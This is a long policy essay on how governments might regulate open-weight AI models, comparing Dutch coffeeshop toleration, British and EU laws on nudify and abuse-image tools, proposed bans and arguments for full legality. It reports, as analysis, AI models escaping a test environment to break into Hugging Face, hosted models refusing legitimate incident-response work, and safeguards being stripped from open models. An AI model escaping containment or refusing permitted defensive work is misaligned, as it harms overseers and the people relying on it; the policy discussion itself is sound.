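The Dutch details come from the Netherlands Enterprise Agency and from Law & More's *Coffeeshop rules in the Netherlands*, a law firm's guide.

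A ban on advertising would probably be the easiest condition to check, since an advert has to be public to work. The service could still state the model's name, size and languages, much as a coffeeshop can put up a sign, but it could not buy adverts or promise a model that "never says no". American courts might object to the ban because the service would be describing its product accurately, though they would have less reason to if the service itself were unlawful and merely tolerated.

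The condition about hard drugs would separate markets, so that someone who wants a model without safeguards to write violent fiction is not offered a phishing kit by the same provider. This works only if the two kinds of product can be told apart, and a general-purpose model can often do both jobs. The rule would therefore have to cover tools adapted or presented for a criminal purpose. A provider could not comply by refusing to run every model that could be used for crime, because any model that can write good emails can also write fraudulent ones.

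Age checks are technically simple for a hosted service, but they require adults to identify themselves, and some would rather download a model. A platform that distributes weights could also check ages, but this would achieve less, because an adult could pass the file to a teenager without the platform knowing.

The quantity cap needs the most adaptation. One copy of a model can produce any amount of text, so the cap would have to apply to service rather than to copies. A limit on each customer's requests would hinder someone sending scam messages in bulk, and a limit on total customers would keep a tolerated provider from becoming a mass-market one. A regulator would have no obvious evidence for setting either number. Providers could also evade a cap on customers by splitting into several companies, so the rule would have to treat companies under common ownership as one.

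A coffeeshop's neighbours can see a nuisance and know where it comes from, but the victim of an AI-written scam may be in another country and have no idea which model wrote the message. A provider would therefore need to keep records long enough to investigate complaints, and customers with innocent but private uses would dislike this record-keeping.

The Dutch rules also forbid coffeeshops to offer cannabis online or deliver it. A hosted model exists only online, so an AI version of the policy could not include this rule and would lose some of the inconvenience that keeps coffeeshops from becoming a mass-market business. But it could keep other parts of the Dutch system. A coffeeshop usually needs an operating permit and a written toleration statement, and the municipality can refuse a permit to an owner with criminal connections. An AI provider with such a statement would know what it had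 to do to stay in business.

### One model, four holders

Suppose a researcher, a hobbyist, a paid hosting service and a fraud ring all have copies of the same model, which writes persuasive messages and has been altered to never refuse a request.

The researcher wants to measure how persuasive the messages are. She may keep the model, modify it further and publish her results. Sending a copy to a colleague would be like the gifts that Alaska allowed. If she uploaded the files for anyone to download, she would be supplying the model to the public, even though she charged nothing. Prosecuting her would probably waste resources, so the authorities would more likely ask the platform to remove the files.

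A hobbyist runs a model at home to write dialogue for a game, and nobody has a reason to interfere. If he opens it to thirty friends from an online forum, he becomes a very small provider, but he would still fall below a sensible cap on users. If thousands of strangers then joined, he would have to meet the conditions for larger providers or close the service. His legal position would change because he served more people, even though he still had the same model file.

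The policy mainly targets the hosting service. It may charge for access as long as it checks ages, limits use, responds to complaints and doesn't advertise. If it broke these conditions, it would lose its toleration statement and could then face prosecution. Banks and cloud companies might cut it off even sooner.

Toleration would not protect the fraud ring that uses the model, because fraud is a crime whatever tools the criminals use, but the ring would keep the model. If it had its own computers, the rules for sellers would not affect it, and the police could no longer charge its members with possession before they had defrauded anyone.

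An offence of possession with criminal intent would fill much of this gap. The Fraud Act 2006 already makes it a crime in England and Wales to possess an article for use in fraud, and defines "article" to include programs and electronic data. That law can cover the fraud ring's copy without making the other three illegal. But prosecutors would have to prove what the ring meant to do, which is harder than proving that it had the file.

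### Bans on supplying nudify tools

Several governments have tried something similar with nudify tools, and Britain's version is the closest to partial toleration. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* has made it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for generating fake intimate images of people, with a maximum sentence of three years. The section does not mention possession. People have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent the creation of images without the subject's consent, and a web host is protected if it did not know what it was storing and removed the tool promptly once it found out.

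*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) states that ministers meant the offence to cover AI models as well as apps, websites and bots. UK Tech News' *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) describes the offence's targets as developers and suppliers who profit from abuse. In October, the government published guidance for police, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

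The British offence is stricter than "grow your own" because it covers someone who adapts a model only for private use. It may also cover some people who only download an adapted model. English courts have treated downloading an indecent image of a child as "making" it, and a prosecutor could argue the same about a downloaded tool. Harmful use is a separate crime. A 2025 law makes it an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of someone without their consent (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*).

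Parliament was stricter about tools for making sexual images of children. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* makes possessing one punishable by up to five years in prison, although the section did not come into force when the Act passed. Parliament thus treated two similar technologies differently, much as Kleiman did with cannabis and cocaine. South Korea goes further with the images themselves. Bailie reports that it can imprison people for up to three years for possessing or even watching sexually explicit deepfakes.

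The European Union's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026. It forbids placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). The ban covers use as well as supply, but it does not make owning a copy an offence. General image generators are also covered unless they have adequate safeguards, such as the detection of abuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

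Köver reports that someone who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards is responsible for the modified model as a new system. For this one kind of harm, this responsibility closes part of the gap left by the AI Act's computation threshold for people who modify models.

American states can also act against suppliers. Under California's AB 621, a civil law passed in 2025, a company such as a payment processor or web host can be liable if it keeps providing services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of what the site does.

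It is too early to know how well the European ban will work, but it started badly. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most visited nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. Their main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent. None of the ten sites tested rejected a realistic AI-generated picture of a person because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The operators had known about the ban since July.

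According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the only leading site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. The European Commission had formally requested information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they were preventing the spread of such tools. Journalists had a list of the sellers on the first day, so finding them was evidently easy, but stopping them is harder when they can operate from outside the EU.

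### When nobody sells the model

Critics can object that most open-weight models are free, so there is no sale to restrict. A cannabis grower normally wants to be paid, but someone who removes a model's safeguards may publish the result out of conviction or for fun. If a platform deletes it, other people can upload it again.

A government could respond by restricting all supply, paid or unpaid, as the British offence already does. But anyone who has a free model could supply it to others, and pursuing all of these people would bring back the problems that partial toleration is supposed to avoid.

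A better reply is that free files do not remove the demand for paid or hosted services. Some models are too large for most people to run. Even at four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, dozens of times the memory of a good home graphics card. Most people who want to use it have to go through a company with suitable hardware.

Convenience also matters when a model is free. Mantzarlis found that at least two nudify sites sent users' photographs to a model labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The ten leading sites together received more than 38 million visits in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. Those visitors could have looked for a free model to run themselves, but they used websites, whose providers authorities can still pursue.

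The sites depend on other businesses. Mantzarlis found them using services from Cloudflare and Google, and found adverts on Meta for the platform behind one of them. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the EU's ban cover the misuse of open-weight models, and that app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars be required to check whom they are serving. These checks could make a foreign site harder to find and less profitable even if no European court could punish its owner.

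This reply is weaker for small models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, and warns that liability does little about misuse by people who aren't running a business. If a small stripped model becomes good enough and installing it becomes as easy as visiting a website, fewer people will need a seller, and restrictions on sale will prevent less harm.

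## The case for banning dangerous model weights

Supporters of a ban think some models are too dangerous to leave in circulation, whether or not anyone profits from them. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, would ban only the models that fail a safety review. He calls outlawing open weights in general "a terrible idea" because open models promote competition and let businesses adapt AI to specialised uses.

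### A review that can end in a ban

The American review of new models is voluntary and excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy wants Congress to replace it with a mandatory programme for all highly capable models, open or closed, foreign or domestic. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. He argues that the review would be ineffective if companies could release models that fail it, and that the government must therefore ban those models.

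Critics reply that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy himself describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told a Chinese model with its safeguards removed that he wanted to start a pandemic, asked it how to make poliovirus, and got an answer. MacCarthy responds that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. This is a fair argument for safeguards, but it supports the review less well, since a pass would reveal little about the version that criminals use.

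Testers can get around this problem by removing the safeguards themselves. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in 2025. The company fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and went ahead with the release. The article calls this standard a moving target. If every developer compares its model with those already available, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

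A ban would be enforced mainly through companies. MacCarthy argues that anyone who wanted a prohibited model would have to download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. As with restrictions on sale, this argument is more convincing for a model as large as Kimi K3 than for small models that people can run at home.

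MacCarthy does not call for penalizing individuals who keep a copy, so his ban would put pressure on the same companies as partial toleration. But the ban would require a cloud provider to stop running a dangerous model, while partial toleration would let it keep running the model if it met certain conditions.

### Deciding before release

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, focus on the decision to publish. They want developers to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Most models would remain free to download. If a leading model crossed a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank give data only to approved users. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without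 getting its files.

Under this proposal, government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. A developer could present a safety case, a structured set of claims about the model's safety, with evidence for each. Models already in circulation would not have to be withdrawn, since many may be low-risk. But Özcan and colleagues accept that future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

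Özcan and colleagues argue that common standards are necessary because each company now decides for itself. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, yet DeepSeek published it with few constraints. General benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge. R1 may therefore have been the safer model, but nobody outside the companies could tell.

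Even if only approved researchers can download the weights, one dishonest or careless recipient can make them public. Meta released its first LLaMA model this way in February 2023, and within about two weeks the weights were circulating on a public file-sharing network. A sandbox avoids this risk, but it rules out some safety work that requires the weights, such as testing how easily someone could retrain the model.

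Some prominent AI scientists also favour restricted access. According to the opinion piece *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated*, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has argued that catastrophic risk justifies restricting access to the most dangerous systems. The piece begins by calling for a ban on open-weight language models but ends by proposing licensed access, controlled distribution and mandatory evaluation. The two policies would have much the same effect on anyone who could not get a licence.

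### Why an imperfect ban might be enough

A ban could help even if many copies survived. MacCarthy expects it to drive dangerous models underground, where they would be as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as stolen credit cards. A company with lawyers and insurers would not build a product on an illegal model, and most casual users would settle for a legal one. Programmers would also have less reason to produce the compressed versions and simple installers that let people run a large model at home.

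A ban may also be easier to introduce before people come to depend on a model. If a government tolerates a model, businesses may conclude that it is acceptable, build products on it and then lobby to keep it. Businesses already lobby for lawful open models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion of these models from the American review partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Businesses that were merely tolerated would be in a weaker position to lobby, but would have the same financial reasons to do so.

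The most serious argument for a ban concerns harms that a few people can cause, which restrictions on sale would do little to prevent. One capable group might be enough to start a pandemic, so the possible benefit of a ban is very large, but such a group would also be among the most willing to look for an illegal copy. A ban might stop would-be attackers who are impatient or incompetent, or force them to ask for help on forums that the police watch. It would do much less to stop determined attackers once the weights were public, so a ban aimed at the worst harms has to come before release.

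Researchers disagree about how close AI models are to enabling such an attack. Yoon's test showed that a stripped model would answer his question, but not that its instructions would have worked. Özcan and colleagues compare reports from RAND, an American research organisation, and the US National Academies of Sciences. Both reports concluded that AI could not yet automate the creation of a biological threat and that an attacker would still need considerable expertise, but RAND was much more worried about how quickly this was changing. The comparison dates from July 2025, and models have become far more capable since.

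### The precedent of child abuse images

The strongest precedent for banning possession of data is the law on child sexual abuse images. Like weights, these images are files that are easy to copy and impossible to recall completely, yet many countries punish people for having them. The US Supreme Court upheld such a law in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), reasoning that punishing possession would reduce demand for new abuse and encourage people to destroy images that continued to harm the victims.

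Britain has extended this approach to AI models. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) explains that AI-generated abuse images were already illegal to make, possess or distribute, but the models adapted to produce them were not. Offenders were fine-tuning ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some were selling the results for large profits. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered a web page with links to models that imitated 128 different victims.

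Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images or help create them. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers both a file of weights and a website that runs them. British nationals and companies can also commit the offence abroad. The section applies to England and Wales, but according to the factsheet, the offence will extend to Scotland and Northern Ireland. In late August 2026, the official online text of the section, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, still listed it as not in force.

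A possession ban of this kind is workable partly because the offence is narrowly defined. According to the factsheet, it will not criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who optimise models specifically for abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also protects people who did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what they possessed, and people who received a generator unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Web hosts have much the same protection as under the offence of supplying nudify tools.

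The prohibited tools also have no legitimate use for the general public. The Act provides defences for the police, the intelligence services and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, which may need to handle them. Ministers can also allow other organisations to possess them for safety testing. With these exceptions, a total ban deprives law-abiding people of almost nothing.

International agreements also help. A 2000 United Nations protocol, whose parties include the United States and China, requires countries to criminalise producing and distributing child abuse images, and possessing them for those purposes. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime also covers simple possession, although countries can opt out of that part. Police investigating a foreign website can therefore often find counterparts in a country where the same conduct is a crime. But these agreements cover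 only images, so other countries would have to decide separately whether to ban the tools.

Police can also recognise known images quickly. The Home Office keeps a database of millions of files from earlier investigations, and border officers can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds, according to the factsheet. The scan detects only images already in the database, but it does not expose the rest of the owner's files.

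Even with these advantages, the law has not kept the images rare. The factsheet reports that the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. These counts depend partly on how hard the IWF looks and mostly reflect better software, so we cannot use them to estimate how many images there would be if possession were legal. They also do not test the new ban on tools. But they are a reason not to expect a possession ban to make a kind of file scarce when it is becoming easier to produce.

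### Whether the precedent fits general-purpose models

Parliament could pass a law like the British offence against models that someone had fine-tuned to help make biological weapons, and few people would object. But suppose a model that can write letters, translate documents and repair software also learned during its ordinary training how to guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. The law would not cover that model, because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose. The British offence likewise leaves legal the general image models that offenders start from.

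A legislature could instead ban models by name. People would then know which models were illegal, but the law would also have to cover derivative models, as the Senate's proposed rule for the Department of Defense does. Prosecutors would have to prove that a model was derived from a banned one. Exact file matching would not help much, because further training changes the numbers in the file.

Another option is to ban any model that scores above a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities. This would cover derivatives, but an ordinary owner could not run the test and might not know the model was illegal. It would be unfair to imprison someone in that position. A developer or a large platform can run the test or pay someone to do so, so a capability threshold is much better suited to controlling publication than to punishing possession.

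A general-purpose model also has many legitimate uses, but the loss from banning one model may be small, because a company that used it for translation could switch to a legal model that was nearly as good. The loss is greater when the dangerous ability is also the useful one, as with finding software flaws. Licences could restore access for established security companies, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software might struggle to get one.

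There is also no international agreement to ban dangerous weights. Özcan and colleagues note that the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 produced a declaration in favour of open-source AI, which had 64 signatories, not including the United States or Britain. The declaration did not deal separately with the most advanced models.

A law against possessing a general-purpose model would therefore lack most of what makes the law on abuse images workable. A ban on publishing and hosting such a model is more realistic because it would apply to a few companies that can test what they distribute. In the United States, it would still face limits under the First Amendment and existing statutes.

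### When only one country bans a model

Critics object that a national ban binds only people who obey the law. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes. Peng argues that an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers from using a model, while bad actors abroad would still download it.

MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments have banned guns anyway, he argues, and greatly improved public safety. They have also banned child abuse images and copyright infringement, although criminals ignore those laws too. The comparison with guns is imperfect because a gun is a physical object that someone has to make and transport. Copyright is an awkward example, since unlawful copying remains common and rights holders tolerate much of it. But he is right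 that a law can be worthwhile even if some people break it. Its value depends on how many dangerous users it stops and how much it harms everyone else. Banning a model that finds software flaws, for example, could weaken people's defences against criminals who kept their copies.

MacCarthy thinks the real enforcement problem is that some hosts, developers and customers are outside American jurisdiction, and that the solution is international cooperation, particularly with China. He thinks the two countries could work together on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI if the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical". They already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He suggests using the AI safety talks that the two governments planned to start in September 2026.

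He also thinks the United States is giving away a bargaining chip. If every model had to meet American safety rules before entering the American market, Chinese developers would have a reason to want an agreement. Washington would have some leverage over companies that want American cloud providers and businesses to use their models, but less over a developer content to publish free files, since Americans could download them without a sale.

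An agreement on biological weapons is plausible because a pandemic would threaten China as much as the United States. The Chinese government could also stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model, which Washington cannot do. The two governments would still have to agree on which models were too dangerous, and each might suspect the other of using safety rules to protect its own companies. China's commerce ministry has already called the American order against DeepSeek discriminatory. A two-country agreement might cover most leading developers at first, but more countries would have to join as training became cheaper.

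## The case for full legality, and for adapting society instead of controlling models

Many supporters of open models reject both a ban and partial toleration. They want it to be clearly legal to publish, host and sell models, and want the law to target people who use them to cause harm. Others doubt that any law can hold back dangerous capabilities for long, and would use the time before they spread to strengthen society's defences.

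### Lawful models, unlawful uses

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that Washington is trying to control the wrong thing. If the government's accusations are true, Moonshot used fraudulent accounts to copy Anthropic's Fable and relied on export-controlled Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand. Both would be misconduct even if Moonshot had kept its weights private, and banning open models would prevent neither.

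Stout would put more responsibility on companies that run models for customers, because they can see new accounts, payments and suspicious patterns of requests long before a regulator could. He thinks these companies may be the "least-cost avoiders", an economist's term for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. He argues that restricting open models instead would protect American laboratories from competition and give them less reason to fix their own security.

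Stout also objects to leaving companies in doubt about what the law allows. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, predicted that the administration might create diffuse "regulatory risk" around Chinese models. Stout argues that this would be protectionism without the burden of proof that trade law imposes. If Chinese developers are giving models away to damage American industry, the government can bring a trade case and present its evidence. His objection is weaker against toleration on published terms, like the coffeeshop rules.

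Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes an economic case against banning Chinese models. It compares a ban to the American tariffs that keep out Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation at home while Chinese manufacturers came to dominate other markets. The comparison is reasonable when the main objection to a model is that it competes too well on price and quality. It offers little guidance on dangerous models, a question the article mostly avoids by dismissing the alleged security threats as poorly supported.

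Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, proposes a fuller division of duties in *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his site dri.es, with each party responsible for the choices it controls. The developer would answer for testing the model and deciding to release it, and the platform for showing where a file came from and that nobody has tampered with it. A company that builds a product on the model would answer for what data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Users would answer for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

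Buytaert would still let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, though he thought one eventually would be. MacCarthy's mandatory safety review is fairly similar, but it puts the burden of proof on developers rather than the government.

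None of these proposals does much about a criminal who runs an open model on his own computer. Supporters of full legality reply that his potential victims can use open models too.

### Why defenders want open models

Their favourite example is a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. To work out what had happened, the company wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the hosted models it tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

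Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own servers. The model helped staff do in hours what usually takes days, and the stolen credentials never left the company's systems. Fortune (2026) identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The attacker turned out to be a combination of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment during a security evaluation.

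Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that attackers ignore guardrails and that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers (Forlini 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, and the company was more cautious in its own disclosure of the incident. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

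The episode shows that safeguards can obstruct legitimate security work at a bad moment. But open weights may not be the only solution, because a provider could approve security teams in advance and relax its safeguards for them, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for some organisations. Just Security reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations access to the Mythos model to find and repair flaws in critical software. A small, unapproved company would still be blocked by the safeguards, and some victims would not want to send stolen passwords to an outside provider.

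GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because it did not refuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when the nonprofit SaferAI tested the model, it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. A strict safety review might have banned the model for that reason. Hugging Face used a compressed version made by Nvidia, which a rule covering derivative models could also have removed. But the model would have helped an attacker just as readily.

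Stout also points to cost, since billions of devices need protection and he doubts that their owners will pay $200 a month for a leading hosted model to detect phishing and review logs. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) support the premise that open models are cheaper, though they are cheaper for attackers too. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

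Brookings also argues that open models can be a foundation for more secure systems because anyone can examine them. Programmers have long made this argument for open-source software, but *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) argues that it applies only partly to models. Outsiders can test published weights and report problems, but without the training data they often cannot find out why a problem arose or fix it at the source, as they could with ordinary code.

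### Whether restrictions push AI out of sight

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an April 2026 paper by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, adds that restrictions can make misuse harder to see. If people lose lawful access to open models and get no supervised alternative, Gomes expects them to use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies or move to providers outside Western regulation.

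He supports this with several facts. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The research firm Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in 2025 and found that 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free programs let people run many of them at home.

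This evidence shows that people evade chip controls and ignore their employers' rules about AI, but it only suggests what would happen if a government restricted model weights. The smuggling case does not show how many buyers gave up, and Gartner asked about public AI tools at work, most of which are probably hosted services. Home use grew while open models were legal, so a ban cannot have caused the growth. To show displacement, Gomes would need a case in which a government restricted weights and someone measured where the users went. His own claim is fairly modest. He accepts that access limits can reduce real risks and argues that displacement may offset the gain.

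Gomes's own remedy is to put controls in computer chips, since chips are physical objects and very few companies make the advanced ones. A proposal called FlexHEG would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks whether the chip's owner is following agreed rules. It could confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain size without revealing anything else about the model. He would start with three rules:

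- Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only on verified machines, which would prevent unauthorised copying.
- Chips would check in with an oversight body at regular intervals and lose some of their abilities if they failed to do so.

An international organisation loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would supervise the system. Gomes recognises that chips without these controls would stay in use for years, and that governments could abuse the controls to spy on researchers or punish rivals. Under his proposal, several parties would have to authorise any enforcement, logs would be public, and rules would expire unless renewed.

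The remedy is also hard to reconcile with his defence of openness. A model that runs only on verified machines is not open in the usual sense, because its developer or a regulator can still decide who uses it. The record of training runs would not show whether someone had removed a model's safeguards, the same weakness he criticises in the EU's computation threshold.

### The adaptation buffer

People who emphasise adaptation expect control to fail eventually. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They proposed also reducing the harm a capability causes once it has spread.

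The policy researcher Helen Toner added a timetable to this idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from malicious actors by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agreed about the danger but thought they had overlooked how quickly AI becomes cheaper.

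The most advanced AI models are very expensive to train, and each new one costs more than the last. But once a model reaches a particular level of ability, matching it quickly gets cheaper. A government can track the most advanced models by watching a few companies with enormous data centres. To stop anyone from getting AI help with a smallpox attack, however, it has to restrict a fixed ability that more people can afford every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. Control would become more intrusive and less effective.

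She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when an ability first appears in leading models and when it becomes widely available. From the start of this period, people can clearly foresee what criminals will soon be able to do. Governments and companies can use the time to prepare, for instance by repairing software with the best models or by training the staff of power companies. The defences should be in place by the time the period ends.

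A government can lengthen the buffer by using limited restrictions to delay wide availability. Toner approves of developers keeping their newest models private for this reason. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data of open models might delay it further. Better forecasts can also lengthen the buffer by letting a government start preparing earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites an encouraging example from early 2025, when researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 to 87 per cent within a year. The leading models reached about 80.

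Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025, are more wary of restrictions. In a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they estimate that open models trail the leading models by a few months at most, so restrictions cannot gain more time than that. A longer delay would require controlling open models and even access to hosted ones, and the government's powers would have to keep growing as training became cheaper. If such a system were society's main defence, one technical breakthrough could defeat it.

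Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their main precedent is software that searches for security flaws automatically. These programs have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone, including criminals, has been able to download them for free. Defenders adopted them and benefited more than attackers, partly because defenders know their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that in the early years of the internet a 15-year-old could take down a major website.

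### How long the buffer lasts

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

For defenders, the lag on the day the open model was released matters more. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September and Moonshot published its model's weights on 4 November, so the buffer for that level of ability lasted 64 days. The other 29 days came after the open model's release. Anthropic may have had a private model that good before September, which would make the buffer somewhat longer, but outsiders could have used the extra time only if the company had warned them.

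Other researchers have measured hacking ability separately. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, both compared open and closed models in July, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a newer estimate in October.

| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
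| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 175 days at release |

The estimates depend heavily on the test. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025, so its own figures suggest that the buffer is shrinking. Epoch AI's later estimate does not clearly continue that trend. Even when models lag on average, a particular ability may already have spread. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws, after Z.ai trained it specifically for such work. Z.ai created a small buffer by delaying publication of the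 weights by two weeks and giving selected security partners access first.

Skilled use of older models can shorten the buffer too. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that within weeks of the Mythos announcement, two security firms got comparable results with older open-weight models. But the newest open models often need expensive hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched leading models within a year, so amateurs may get an ability some months after well-equipped criminals do.

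### What defenders can finish in time

A few months can be enough for a well-run software project to adapt. In a collaboration with Mozilla, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. After Mozilla gained access to Mythos, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 alone, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

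Progress has been slower outside Mozilla, which has experienced engineers and a browser that can update itself. Aspen Digital concludes that Mythos and similar models greatly sped up the discovery of flaws without speeding up repair to match. Repairs also don't protect users until they are installed. The software developer who writes as jyn thinks the industry can now find and fix its flaws, and that the hard part is deploying the fixes.

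A burst of published repairs protects people who install them quickly, but it can increase the danger for those who don't, because an attacker can study each repair to find the original flaw. Anthropic reports that its security researchers gave Mythos 18 recent Firefox repairs and that it built working attacks from 8 of them without help. Open models can now do this too. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

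Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Many of these have few security staff, and some depend on old equipment that they cannot easily update or switch off. A few months would be enough to warn them, make backups and plan for recovery, but replacing the equipment would usually take much longer.

The same is true of biology. Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing a universal flu vaccine. A determined government could start screening or buying masks within months, but scientists have been working on a universal flu vaccine for decades.

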